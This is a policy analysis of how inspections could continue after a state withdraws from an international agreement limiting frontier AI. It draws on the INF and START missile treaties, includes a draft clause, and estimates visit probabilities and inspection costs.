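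A state could leave on twelve months' notice, under the same "supreme interests" test as in the INF Treaty. During that time it would have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous systems. It would send its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment abroad into approved custody, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. After leaving, it would still face "protective actions" if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These include sabotage and military strikes, normally after sanctions and other pressure had failed. *Article XV*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, has the same terms but a different name for the inspectorate.

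The MIRI researchers say these exit duties go beyond the withdrawal provisions they readily found in past treaties, but the draft does not provide for inspections after exit.

### Inspections that stop at the exit

Under the draft, inspectors would have continuous access to a state's declared chips while it remains a party. The state would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. It would also have to open a suspected secret site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year. These duties bind only parties, so they would lapse on the day the state's withdrawal took effect. Other states would then depend on satellites, spies and informants. After a state withdraws, the draft mentions verification there only as a way to end a protective action, once the coalition has confirmed that the threat is gone.

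This is reasonable if the removal works, because inspectors would have little to inspect in a state without chips. But removal covers only the chips that inspectors know about, and the state could later refill the empty buildings. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far. The state could presumably install new chips sooner in an empty hall that kept its power supply and cooling.

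Finke would also shorten the notice period to four months. He imagines a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a site for them. The parties would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. The MIRI draft allows a state about as long, 120 days, just to find its chips and gather them into declared sites. A departing state would struggle to ship all its chips abroad in that time, so more of the checking would have to happen after it left.

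The alternative is to let inspectors return to a state's data centres for a fixed number of years after it leaves the agreement. This inspection period could also supplement the MIRI draft. The chips would be removed during the notice period, and inspectors would return afterwards to check that the buildings were still empty.

### When the period starts and how long it lasts

The INF inspection period began when the treaty entered into force, but a period that follows a state's exit can't start then, because nobody knows in advance when a state will leave. If it started on the day the state gave notice, its first twelve months would pass while the state was still a party and subject to ordinary inspections.

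The inspection period should start on the day the withdrawal takes effect. If inspectors have not yet certified that a site's chips are gone or disabled, the period for that site should start with the certification instead, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for converted plants. A state would then gain nothing by stalling. The inspectorate could stall too, so the clause also needs the missile treaties' 60-day limit for closeout inspections.

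The right length is harder to determine. The MIRI researchers say that AI chips typically last only a few years, so after five years most of the chips a state had at exit would be worn out or obsolete. That is a better reason for a specific number than anyone gave for the INF Treaty's thirteen years. But the researchers also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 16 of the remaining chips could do work that had once needed about 3,900.

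Five years is therefore a guess. A cautious drafter might write ten and let the parties shorten the period later, since a state that has left the agreement would readily accept fewer years but would almost certainly refuse more.

### Which sites stay on the list

If the list were frozen on the day of notice, a state planning to leave could keep its most useful sites off it by closing them a month earlier. The INF Treaty partly dealt with this problem (*Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR*, 1987). If a party emptied a listed base before entry into force and left it out of the first data exchange, the base still counted as eliminated, which apparently kept it open to later inspection as a former base. For data centres, the list should include every site the state declared in the five years before notice.

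The INF Treaty also froze the number, location and boundaries of missile bases. An AI agreement could not do this for data centres, because companies keep building them. The list of declared sites would have to grow while a state was a member. After the state gave notice of withdrawal, only sites discovered later could be added.

Closed and converted sites should stay on the list, as they did under both missile treaties. A converted data centre may be harder to check than a converted missile base, because a hall of ordinary servers has the same kind of racks, cables and cooling as a hall of AI chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, non-AI work uses more than 80 per cent of data centre power, so the owner would have many legitimate reasons to convert.

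The sale of a declared site is mostly a new problem, because governments owned the missile bases, while the MIRI draft lets chips and buildings remain privately owned. The duty to admit inspectors should therefore stay with the site when it is sold, and each party would need a domestic law that binds any buyer. A company that sells a building may also keep the chips and install them elsewhere, so the agreement has to track the two separately. The MIRI draft helps with this by treating even a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

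Scher and Thiergart prefer to regulate chips rather than buildings. A rule for every data centre above five megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, most of which would have no AI chips and some of which run classified government networks. The list should therefore include only sites that have held AI chips above the agreed threshold.

### Resident inspectors and limits on access

Inspectors can't see what happens between visits, and Ansari notes that visits take a lot of labour. An agreement could put resident inspectors at the largest sites and make short-notice visits to the rest, a division that follows the INF Treaty.

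The INF cut-off for resident monitoring depended on production in both countries, which suited a treaty that both still belonged to. After a party withdraws, a cut-off based only on the site, as in START, would make more sense. Resident inspectors could leave once the site had held no working AI chips for twelve consecutive months, and return if chips came back.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict inspections to the largest groups of chips. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. This would be a reasonable way to begin inspections among cooperating states, but it would be too narrow for a state that had left the agreement, because remote monitoring might have stopped and inspectors would need to know whether the building contained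 any chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking that data centres have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors should therefore be able to enter every room on the site, much as the Soviets accepted for missile bases in May 1988. They would not need to read any files, because finding chips that the state was supposed to have removed would be enough to show a violation. The MIRI draft would let sensitive facilities have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but a state that has left the agreement can easily unplug automated equipment. Without physical access to military sites, the parties would probably have very little assurance about them.

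### How many visits are enough

The final INF rate was ten visits a year. At that rate, a given site on a list of 130, roughly the number of Soviet INF sites, would have had a 33 per cent chance of being visited in five years. On a list of 31, the American total, the chance would have been 86 per cent.

If inspectors visit *q* different sites each year from a list of *N*, the chance that they visit a given site at least once in *T* years is

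1 − (1 − *q*/*N*)^*T*

If inspectors visit 10 of 130 sites each year, a given site's chance of escaping a visit is 120/130 in one year and (120/130)^5, or 67 per cent, over five. The formula assumes that inspectors choose sites at random each year, use the whole quota, never visit a site twice in the same year and ignore earlier findings. It also assumes that the list stays the same length and the host never refuses a visit.

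Real inspectors would break some of these assumptions, often for good reasons. If second visits were banned, the manager of a site inspected in January would know that nobody was coming back until the next year. If inspectors could choose any site on each visit, including one they had just seen, the two figures would fall slightly, to 32 and 81 per cent. Inspectors with good intelligence would be more likely to visit a suspicious site and less likely to visit the others.

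Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, provides a plausible list. In late November 2026 it covered 96 large AI data centres, with more in the United States than in any other country. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a shorter list of projects, found in investment documents and tenders that Bloomberg reviewed. China may not build all 39, and it has others elsewhere, but the number is useful for comparison. The last row of the table uses a round number based on another Epoch database, which has more than 500 groups of AI chips and supercomputers.

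| List | Sites | Chance of a visit within one year, at ten visits a year | Within five years | Visits a year needed for a 90 per cent chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American INF sites | 31 | 32% | 86% | 12 |
| Planned Chinese data centres | 39 | 26% | 77% | 15 |
| Epoch AI's large data centres | 96 | 10% | 42% | 36 |
| Soviet INF sites | 130 | 8% | 33% | 48 |
| A much fuller list | 500 | 2% | 10% | 185 |

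The row for 96 sites is probably too optimistic for a worldwide agreement. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an earlier version of the list, with 86 sites, covered only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The rest is presumably spread over many smaller sites. Epoch also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. A team might not be able to inspect all of such a campus in the 24 hours that INF inspectors had.

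An equal number of visits to each state would favour the state with more sites, as it favoured the Soviet Union. A quota set as a share of each state's listed sites would treat them alike. If inspectors visited a quarter of the sites each year, each site would have a 76 per cent chance of a visit in five years, however long the list is. Alternatively, the inspectorate could require a state to gather its chips into fewer places, as the MIRI draft allows. If the 96 sites became 48, ten visits a year would give each site a 69 per cent chance of a visit in five years, instead of 42 per cent.

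Random visits are also as likely at a small site as at a huge one. The five largest data centres on Epoch's list have about 26 per cent of the list's total power capacity. In the Chinese plans, one site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, would have 70 per cent of the processing capacity. Resident inspectors at a few sites could therefore watch a large share of the chips. But one of Epoch's five largest sites is in Malaysia, which would have to make its own commitment to admit inspectors, as the INF Treaty's basing countries did.

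A five-year probability can also make the inspections look better than they are. If someone used one of the 96 sites for a banned three-month training run, ten visits a year would give inspectors only a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving during the run. A quota of this size could discourage a state from keeping chips somewhere for years, but would do little about a single run.

### Disputes and the last day

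Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection of a suspected secret site by consensus. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. *Article X* in If Anyone Builds It would require only a majority, but with two members, both would still have to agree. The missile treaties were better on this point because a party needed nobody's approval to use its inspection quota, and their commissions dealt with disputes afterwards.

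The clause should work the same way. An inspectorate would choose the sites, and a commission would hear complaints about access or equipment. The departed state should have a seat on the commission but no veto. Without a seat, it could object to an inspector's conduct only by refusing inspectors entry. The MIRI draft's deadlines for ordinary disputes, 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, would suit a commission that had to act before someone could move the chips.

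The closing procedure can follow the missile treaties fairly closely, but it should allow more time than START's 46 days. Six months would give the commission time to arrange a final count, the removal of cameras and seals, and any temporary rules for equipment still in transit. The inspectors' duty to protect what they learned should not expire.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its numbers are placeholders, and negotiators would have to settle the actual values.

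1. When a Party gives notice of withdrawal, its site list contains every data centre it has declared in the previous five years. Closing, selling or converting a site does not remove it from the list.
2. The Inspectorate may visit listed sites for five years after the withdrawal takes effect. If it has not yet certified that the AI chips at a site are gone or disabled, the five years for that site begin with the certification. If the State offers access for this purpose and the Inspectorate does not use it within 60 days, the site counts as certified.
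3. Each year the Inspectorate may make short-notice visits equal to a quarter of the listed sites, or ten if that is more. It may return to the same site. The State shall grant access within 24 hours.
4. Resident inspectors may stay at any site that held more than 100,000 H100-equivalents on the day of notice. They shall leave when it has held no working AI chips for twelve consecutive months, and may return if chips do.
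5. Inspectors may enter every room, count and test chips, and examine seals and power supplies. They may not read or copy stored data.
6. The State shall account for every registered chip until inspectors have seen it destroyed, in approved custody or at a listed site. Any place to which a registered chip has moved joins the list.
7. During the same period, the withdrawn State may make as many visits to the remaining Parties' declared sites, on the same terms.
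8. If the State does not grant access in time, the Inspectorate shall report a refusal. The measures in the Annex begin five days later unless the other members of the Commission agree to suspend them.
9. This Article, and the legal protection of inspectors, shall bind the State and the remaining Parties until the period ends, despite the withdrawal.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The short-notice visits, the 60-day rule and the cut-off for residents adapt INF provisions. The register of individual chips resembles START's missile identifiers. Neither treaty has a counterpart to paragraphs 7, 8 and 9, or to the rule that a place joins the list when a registered chip moves there.

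### A closed site and missing chips

Suppose a state has a declared data centre with 20,000 H100s. It announces that the site has closed, secretly moves the chips to a warehouse and gives notice of withdrawal a month later.

The site stays on the list because the state had declared it within the previous five years. Inspectors arrive and find an empty hall. Their register lists 20,000 serial numbers, but the state can't show them the chips, a certificate of destruction or a receipt from approved custody. That violates paragraph 6, even though nobody knows where the chips are. If the clause covered only the building, there would be no violation, because a closed site is supposed to be empty.

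The clause would help much less with finding the warehouse. The warehouse would join the list as soon as a registered chip moved there, but inspectors can't visit a place they don't know about. The MIRI researchers estimate that 20,000 H100s use 14 megawatts before cooling. They think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten were less confident that even large sites could be found if the owner took care to hide them. The state could also divide the chips among twenty buildings, although slow connections between them would make a large training run harder.

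Baker and colleagues list several sources that could narrow the search, such as infrared images and the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment. If one of these pointed to the warehouse, inspectors could check it with a short-notice visit. Under the MIRI draft, they would need the council's approval while the state was a party to the agreement and would have no right to enter after it withdrew.

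If the state waited until after its exit to move the chips, inspectors would have roughly a one-in-four chance of visiting the site in the first year. A site of this size would have no resident inspectors under paragraph 4. Seals and tamper-evident cameras would help, but someone would have to visit to read them. The parties could reduce this delay by lowering the threshold for resident inspectors, or avoid most of it by requiring the chips to leave the country before the exit.

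The clause does not help inspectors find chips that the state never registered. They could account for all 20,000 registered chips and still know nothing about a separate stock.

### If the state refuses entry

A state that leaves an AI agreement to build what the agreement banned will probably refuse to admit inspectors. A survival clause makes the refusal unlawful, but Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless each has the technology to shut down the others' chips. A government that has just left the agreement has already accepted much of the damage to its reputation.

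The clause could even encourage cheating. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Five years of inspections after exit would make leaving openly less attractive than staying in and hiding chips, or than suspending cooperation as Russia did under New START. A government might also refuse to join. Paragraph 7 reduces this problem slightly, because a state that left could keep inspecting its rivals, which would be valuable if it had left because it feared they were cheating.

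#### Chips in custody

Other states could take control of a withdrawing state's chips before it leaves, so that they don't have to rely on its cooperation afterwards. The MIRI draft provides for this during the notice period. A state determined to keep its chips could still refuse, but the others would learn of the refusal while it was still a party, perhaps with most of the twelve months remaining, and could respond before its inspection duties ended.

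The researchers also mention three stronger arrangements, which they left out of the draft:

- The United States and China could each install switches that let the other permanently shut off its chips.
- New chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working, and the approvals would stop when a state left.
- Key data centres could be built in third countries, where the host could seize them.

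All three would work without anyone entering the territory of the state that had withdrawn. But they would give foreigners the power to disable computing that a government might need, possibly in a crisis. An attacker who broke into the shut-off system could disable that computing too. The switches and approvals would also need secure hardware that does not yet exist. The MIRI researchers think two to five years is the most relevant estimate for developing it, and replacing or modifying existing chips would take more time. Third-country sites need no new technology, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to put most of its AI infrastructure where the other might persuade the host to seize it.

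Custody and later inspections work well together because a state that has really handed over its chips has little left to hide in the empty buildings, and can admit inspectors without giving up much. If a state has kept its chips, the same visits would reveal that, so the clause is most likely to work where the earlier removal has succeeded.

#### Benefits released in stages

In a post defending the draft, MIRI proposes that members get access to the coalition's computing for beneficial uses, while non-members face restrictions on chips and trade. A similar incentive could continue after exit. The parties might hold money for a departing state and release a fifth of it after each year of completed inspections. The 20,000 chips in the example were worth about $625 million at 2025 prices, so compensation for handing them over could matter to a smaller country.

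The benefits offered for accepting inspections should not include chips, since that would return what the agreement had just removed. Access to computers in another country would be safer, because the host could monitor the work and stop it. North Korea admitted inspectors for 21 months under a broadly similar exchange, which suggests that benefits can secure temporary access. However, offering benefits might also encourage a state to threaten withdrawal to obtain them, and would have little effect on the United States or China, which would supply most of the benefits themselves.

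#### Consequences agreed in advance

The parties could also agree on penalties for refusing an inspection. In the MIRI draft, protective actions require credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. A refusal is weak evidence of that, because the government may be protecting military secrets in the same building. The annex to the clause should therefore begin with measures such as stopping chip exports and the supply of spare parts and rented computing. Automatic military action after a refusal would be reckless, particularly against a country with nuclear weapons.

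Automatic penalties would be faster because other governments would not need months to agree on whether to accuse a powerful country. The departing state would also know the penalties beforehand. Export controls could hurt a state that depends on foreign chips, and MIRI notes that its existing chips would gradually wear out. The controls would hurt China less if it built its own supply chain.

MIRI's post presents the sanctions on North Korea as a good example of how to deal with a country pursuing a dangerous technology. The notes to the draft treaty are more realistic and state that those sanctions did not stop the nuclear programme. A fixed schedule of penalties might sway a state that was unsure about leaving or needed foreign suppliers. But a government that believed its survival depended on the chips would probably accept the penalties and keep the inspectors out.

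## Costs, staff and travel

In *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), the Congressional Budget Office forecast that the United States would spend about twice as much each year on receiving Soviet INF inspectors as on sending its own. The inspecting country paid its inspectors and flew them to the host's point of entry. The host paid for travel inside the country, escorts, meals and lodging, and for any work at its own sites to keep secrets from the inspectors.

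The table groups the office's figures by side, in millions of 1990 dollars. The last row uses American consumer prices, which are now roughly 2.5 times their 1990 level.

| American costs | INF, one-time | INF, per year | START, one-time | START, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting Soviet sites | 75–105 | 11–22 | 25–175 | 28–82 |
| Hosting inspectors and preparing American sites | 115–165 | 21–40 | 70–400 | 61–285 |
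| Eliminating American weapons | 55–135 | None | 260–1,090 | None |
| Planning, management and research | 55–115 | 5–15 | 55–165 | 10–25 |
| Total | 300–520 | 37–77 | 410–1,830 | 99–392 |
| Total in today's dollars | 750–1,300 | 90–190 | 1,000–4,600 | 250–980 |

The START columns are much less reliable than the INF ones. In February 1990 the Congressional Budget Office still wrote, in *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty*, that nobody could estimate the treaty's verification costs with confidence. By September the office had assumed resident monitors at four or five plants in each country. In the end the United States monitored two plants, one of them for only five months, and Russia monitored none.

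Protecting secrets was the largest single expense of hosting inspectors. The US government reportedly spent about $100 million, or $250 million in today's money, on securing communications around the Magna plant in Utah, where Soviet inspectors measured lorries. That was nearly all of the one-time cost of the Magna post. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk cost about $40 million, including development.

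OTA's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by Congress's technology advisers, also called site preparation the major cost of inspections. It estimated that the United States would spend perhaps a few hundred million dollars if it had to prepare some tens of sites for START, and tens of billions if it had to prepare many hundreds. The cost therefore depended more on how many sites inspectors might enter than on how many they visited.

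### Forecasts and later figures

Harahan's history of the On-Site Inspection Agency reports an early estimate that the INF inspections would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Later figures were much lower. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996) compares several of them, including those by the General Accounting Office (GAO, Congress's auditor) and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, a research centre that works for the Pentagon).

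| Source | What the figure covers | Kind of figure | At the time | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early planners | All INF inspection work, per year | Forecast | Over $120m | Over $330m |
| Congressional Budget Office, 1990 | INF compliance and inspection, per year | Forecast, using two years' experience | $35–75m | $90–190m |
| OTA, 1990 | The agency's direct INF costs, per year | Current cost | About $40m | About $100m |
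| GAO, 1991 | Monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna, per year | Estimate | $12.4m | $33m |
| GAO, 1991 | One American short-notice visit | Estimate | $60,000 | About $160,000 |
| IDA, 1992 | All INF monitoring | Estimate | $490m | About $1.2bn |
| US Army and Air Force, 1988–91 | Destroying American missiles | Actual spending | $128m | About $320m |

Only the last row records money actually spent, and it is near the top of the Congressional Budget Office's range for that work. Krass nevertheless concludes that the early estimates of monitoring costs were too high "by a considerable margin". He is probably right about the planners' estimates, but part of the difference he finds with the Congressional Budget Office's estimates comes from accounting. The office tried to estimate what a private firm would charge for the whole job, including military pay. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) explains that the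 available cost figures left out the salaries of full-time military personnel, some full-time civilians and everyone on temporary duty.

The omitted salaries could be large. The Congressional Budget Office allowed $250 a day for each military inspector, including living expenses, and doubled the length of a trip to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. Ten inspectors on a seven-day trip therefore cost $35,000 before travel. Uncounted salaries of even half that amount, $17,500, would add almost 30 per cent to the cost of a $60,000 visit, whereas Krass thinks that hidden costs typically add a few per cent to explicit ones.

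None of these figures includes much for satellites. Krass estimated that if arms control accounted for a tenth of the main satellite and signals intelligence budgets, that tenth would come to about $1 billion a year. He thought the INF share was small, because checking that a base stays empty needs fewer photographs than tracking a permitted force.

### Votkinsk and the years after 1991

The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the Votkinsk post at $45–50 million to set up and $10–20 million a year to run ($25–50 million in today's dollars). Teams of thirty rotated about every three weeks, and each rotation cost $600,000–700,000 in pay and living expenses and $45,000–80,000 in flights.

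Magna was more expensive for the United States, at $20–30 million a year, although the inspectors there were Soviet. Each rotation needed 50 to 60 Americans to escort, translate for and guard about 30 inspectors. A host that wants to watch inspectors day and night may need two people for every inspector.

GAO expected the 125 American short-notice visits in the ten years after the last missiles were eliminated to cost $7.5 million. At its figure of $60,000 a visit, fifteen visits a year cost $900,000 and ten cost $600,000. The two monitoring posts together cost 14 to 21 times as much a year. This comparison is slightly unfair because the figure for the posts includes hosting at Magna, while the figure for the visits covers only American travel to the other side's bases. Even so, most of the money clearly went to resident monitoring.

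The posts and visits together come to about $130 million for 1991 to 2001, or $350 million today. The Congressional Budget Office's annual range implies $350–750 million for the same decade, or roughly $0.9–1.9 billion today. Both totals are projections from the start of the period. The actual cost was probably between them, since the lower figure leaves out many salaries and the cost of hosting short-notice visits, and the Budget Office's estimates for other treaties proved high. For example, it forecast running costs of at least $25 million a year for the 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), while the inspection agency attributed $8.6 million to that treaty in 1994, though again without military salaries.

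The agency's whole budget also stayed modest. Krass reports that keeping staff ready to monitor nuclear tests cost $4 million, about 8 per cent of the agency's 1995 budget. That implies a total budget of about $50 million ($110 million today) for all its treaties, less than half of what the early planners had expected for INF alone.

### From 42 people to more than 850

On 8 February 1988, 40 military personnel and two civilians reported to a vacant office in Washington to start the agency, according to its official history, On-Site Inspection Agency (2019). Inspections might begin in less than 90 days. Harahan puts the staff at 241 in 1990, well below the early estimate of 400, but the 241 probably excludes many of the contractors at Votkinsk and the people other agencies lent for single trips.

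The On-Site Inspection Agency had 517 staff by 1991. Its brochure *A New Era in Arms Control*, from about 1996, attributes the growth mainly to START and the CFE Treaty. President George H. W. Bush had told the agency in May 1990 to prepare for both treaties, and for agreements on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. By the time of the brochure, the agency had more than 850 staff. Neither figure is therefore the number of people needed to inspect INF sites.

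Lajoie looked for officers who knew the Soviet forces or the missiles, and for Russian linguists. There were no experienced treaty inspectors to hire. The U.S. Congress later found in its *National Defense Authorization Act* that the country had not been "fully prepared" to staff the first inspections. GAO advised finding and hiring trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, which means paying them before the legislature has approved the treaty.

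START benefited from this experience. The agency trained 12 teams and held more than 170 practice inspections at American facilities before the treaty took effect. From March to June 1995 it carried out 66 baseline inspections and hosted 34.

The American inspection agency could grow quickly because it was part of the Defense Department, which had 3.3 million people and its own aircraft. The task force that planned it had also considered placing it in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had 188 people and a budget of $29 million. An independent AI inspectorate would have to recruit and pay everyone itself, so the inspection agency's budget would understate the inspectorate's costs.

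### Aircraft, airports and field offices

Short-notice inspections are expensive partly because people and aircraft have to be kept ready between inspections. Each host had to keep transport on call to meet the nine-hour limit, and the standing flight clearances covered only approved routes, aircraft and crews. Each side could list up to 200 inspectors for visits, another 200 for portal monitoring and 200 aircrew.

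The agency met foreign teams at two American airports, Dulles near Washington and Travis Air Force Base near San Francisco. Its own inspectors left for western sites from Frankfurt and for eastern ones from Yokota in Japan. Small units in American embassies helped these inspectors on arrival, and a staff member from the units met each team that landed at Ulan-Ude.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated travel costs of $12,000 to $80,000 for an American team's visit to a Soviet base. The Soviets often used Aeroflot, their national airline, which saved money but made inspections less of a surprise. The office expected later treaties to save money by having one team inspect two to four sites on each trip abroad. Inspectors under an AI agreement could do this too, if they could keep the second site secret until they had finished at the first.

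### An estimate for data centres

The following estimate is the author's own. The low case uses the 96 large AI data centres on Epoch AI's November 2026 list, and the high case uses a round 500 from its wider database. In both cases, inspectors visit a quarter of the sites each year. Most unit prices are Congressional Budget Office figures in today's dollars. Equipment costs, team sizes in the low case and the high rate of pay are assumptions.

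| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 96 | 500 |
| Short-notice visits a year | 24 | 125 |
| Inspectors per visit | 6 | 10 |
| Days per visit, including travel | 7 | 14 |
| Daily cost of a visiting inspector | $1,250 | $3,000 |
| International travel per visit | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Escorts per visit | 6 | 20 |
| Host's transport per visit | $20,000 | $200,000 |
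| Monitoring equipment per site | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Site preparation per site | $625,000 | $2.5 million |
| Sites with resident inspectors | 5 | 20 |
| Residents present at each | 10 | 30 |
| Escorts on duty for them at each | 10 | 60 |
| Downtime per visit | None | One day for 20,000 chips |

Escorts and residents cost $1,250 a day in both cases, which is the 1990 rate for a contractor in today's money. If *V* is the number of visits, *n* the size of the team, *d* the days per visit, *p* the daily cost and *t* the travel cost, the yearly cost of short-notice visits is

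*V* × (2*ndp* + *t*)

In the low case, one visit costs 2 × 6 × 7 × $1,250 + $30,000, or $135,000, and 24 visits cost about $3.2 million. The factor of 2 doubles the paid time, as in the 1990 study, and also applies to escorts and residents. Equipment and site preparation are one-time costs, spread here over five years.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits | 3 | 130 |
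| Resident inspectors | 46 | 548 |
| Equipment | 2 | 100 |
| Headquarters and analysis | 13 | 63 |
| Inspectorate's total | 63 | 840 |
| Escorts and transport for visits | 3 | 113 |
| Escorts for residents | 46 | 1,095 |
| Site preparation | 12 | 250 |
| Downtime | 0 | 43 |
| Hosts' total | 61 | 1,500 |

Together, the two sides would spend about $124 million a year in the low case and $2.3 billion in the high case. The real cost would probably be well below $2.3 billion, because the high case includes the expensive option every time. Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.

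Resident inspectors and their escorts account for at least 70 per cent of the cost in both cases. Replacing half of them with cameras and seals would save far more than cutting the number of visits, though the replacement makes more sense while a state is still a member.

#### Checking it against other inspectorates

According to Krass, the IAEA spent about $70 million a year on nuclear safeguards in the mid-1990s and carried out about 9,500 person-days of inspection a year. Including headquarters and equipment, that is roughly $7,400 per day of inspection, or $16,000 in today's money. At that rate, the 1,008 inspector-days of visits in the low case would cost about $16 million, compared with the estimate of $18 million for visits, equipment and headquarters. The 17,500 days in the high case would cost about $280 million, compared with the estimate of $293 million.

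The assumptions are too rough to expect such a close match, but it suggests that the estimated cost of visits is about right. The estimated workload can be compared with that of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, which used 3,530 inspector-days in 2024. That is more than three times the low case and about a fifth of the high case.

Neither check supports the figures for residents. Fifty residents at five sites would work a total of 18,250 days a year, nearly twice as many as the IAEA needed in 1994 for more than 800 facilities and other locations. The estimate of their cost is based only on Votkinsk, where a team of thirty cost $25–50 million a year in today's money. The high case gives $27 million a year for a team of that size.

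The IAEA's experience also shows the risk of a budget that does not grow with the work. Its safeguards budget stayed level in real terms from 1984, while the agency took on about ten more facilities a year. Between 1990 and 1994, its inspection days fell by 14 per cent, and the share of facilities where it fully met its goals dropped from 83 to 68 per cent. The number of AI data centres is growing too, so members should pay a fee for each declared site or chip instead of a fixed sum.

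### Specialists, downtime and company property

AI companies can pay far more than a government inspectorate usually does. Raising the daily cost of all six inspectors in the low case from $1,250 to $3,000 would add about $147,000 to each visit. But a team that counts chips and checks seals mainly needs electricians, data-centre technicians and linguists. If only two of the six were AI specialists, the extra cost would be $49,000 per visit. Re-running training samples would take more AI specialists, though many of them could work from headquarters.

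Money won't solve every recruitment problem. An inspector who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, and one who has just left the inspectorate may know the secrets of that company's rivals. A waiting period before and after the job would help, but the inspectorate would have to pay people during it. Security checks would also take time and could cause disputes. Krass notes that hosts assumed most foreign inspectors were trained intelligence personnel, and the American agency had a senior FBI official as a deputy director for counterintelligence. An AI inspectorate would need staff whom rival governments would all admit, so it should begin checking them well before the agreement takes effect.

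Downtime would be a new kind of cost for most hosts. A visit to an empty missile base interrupted very little, whereas a data centre earns money every hour. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example cost about $625 million. If they last five years, each idle day wastes about $340,000 of their value, not counting lost profit or the power and staff the owner still pays for. For 100,000 chips, the loss is $1.7 million a day. The Congressional Budget Office allowed $100,000 to $5 million (up to $12.5 million in today's money) for disruption at a factory, including compensation to private owners for lost output.

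Most checks would not require a shutdown, since inspectors can read serial numbers and examine seals while the chips run. The agreement should list the tests that do require one and let the operator schedule each shutdown within a short window. Otherwise a company could call any inspection an expensive interruption, or an inspectorate could use repeated shutdowns as punishment.

Missile treaties also saved their members money, which an AI agreement might not do. In 1988 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that giving up the INF missiles would save as much as $1.1 billion a year in operating costs. GAO's figures were much lower, at $219 million and $240 million for the first two years, but still exceeded the cost of inspections. Closing a data centre saves money on electricity and staff, but the owner also loses the income from it.

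Inspection costs are harder to divide when several countries are involved, since a company from one country may run a data centre in a second for customers in a third. The draft rules for the CFE Treaty are a useful model because they dealt with American bases in Europe. The country under inspection would pay for escorts at its own base, and the host country would probably pay for travel, food, lodging and escorts on the way there. For a data centre, the operator could pay for escorts inside the building, and the host government could pay for everything outside it.

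Companies would want a say in these rules. GAO recommended letting American contractors respond to treaty proposals that affected their property, and the Pentagon later ran a programme to help them protect trade secrets during inspections. Preparing a site could cost $625,000 to $2.5 million, which a small operator might not be able to afford. Governments that want companies to declare every site should pay at least part of that cost.

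### Who pays after a state leaves

Under the INF rules, a state that had left the agreement would pay the host's share of inspection costs, including escorts, aircraft and hotels. It would be paying for its rivals to inspect it under an agreement it no longer wanted. It could try to avoid an inspection without openly refusing it by saying that it had no money for a plane.

The nuclear testing treaties of the 1970s had a better rule for this purpose. The country checking a test apparently had to pay all the costs except building lodging. The remaining members of an AI agreement should do the same after a withdrawal and pay for escorts and transport at published rates. The United States has paid another country's treaty costs before. Krass estimates that it contributed an average of $140 million a year in the early 1990s to carrying out START in the former Soviet Union.

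Suppose a state leaves the agreement with 39 listed sites, the number in the Chinese plans, and one of them has resident inspectors. If the inspectorate makes ten visits a year, as the illustrative clause would allow, the estimated cost including escorts would be about $21 million a year in the low case and $102 million in the high one, or roughly $100–500 million over five years. The 115,000 chips in those plans would cost about $3.6 billion at the price used above, so five years of inspections would cost 3 to 14 per cent as much as the chips.

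Members should pay this money into a fund before any state leaves. Once a state has left, it would have no reason to contribute, and the others might use up the inspection period arguing over their shares. A deposit for each registered chip would make the states with the most to inspect pay the most. The fund could return a state's deposit, with interest, after the last completed inspection, and keep it if the state refused to admit inspectors.

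The clause would therefore need a tenth paragraph, on payment:

10. The Inspectorate shall pay the reasonable costs of inspections after withdrawal, including escorts and transport, from a fund to which each Party contributes while it is a member. A dispute about payment shall not delay an inspection.

At Votkinsk, the two governments spent years working out which treaty's accounting rules applied, but inspectors continued monitoring at the plant gate throughout. In 1993, Congress passed a rule, recorded in the U.S. Code, on accounting for reimbursable expenses that the Pentagon had incurred on behalf of the Soviet Union or its successors. Governments on reasonable terms can settle such bills later, but a state that has left an agreement may prefer to prolong the dispute. If inspections stopped in the meantime, each month of delay would use up part of a five-year inspection period.
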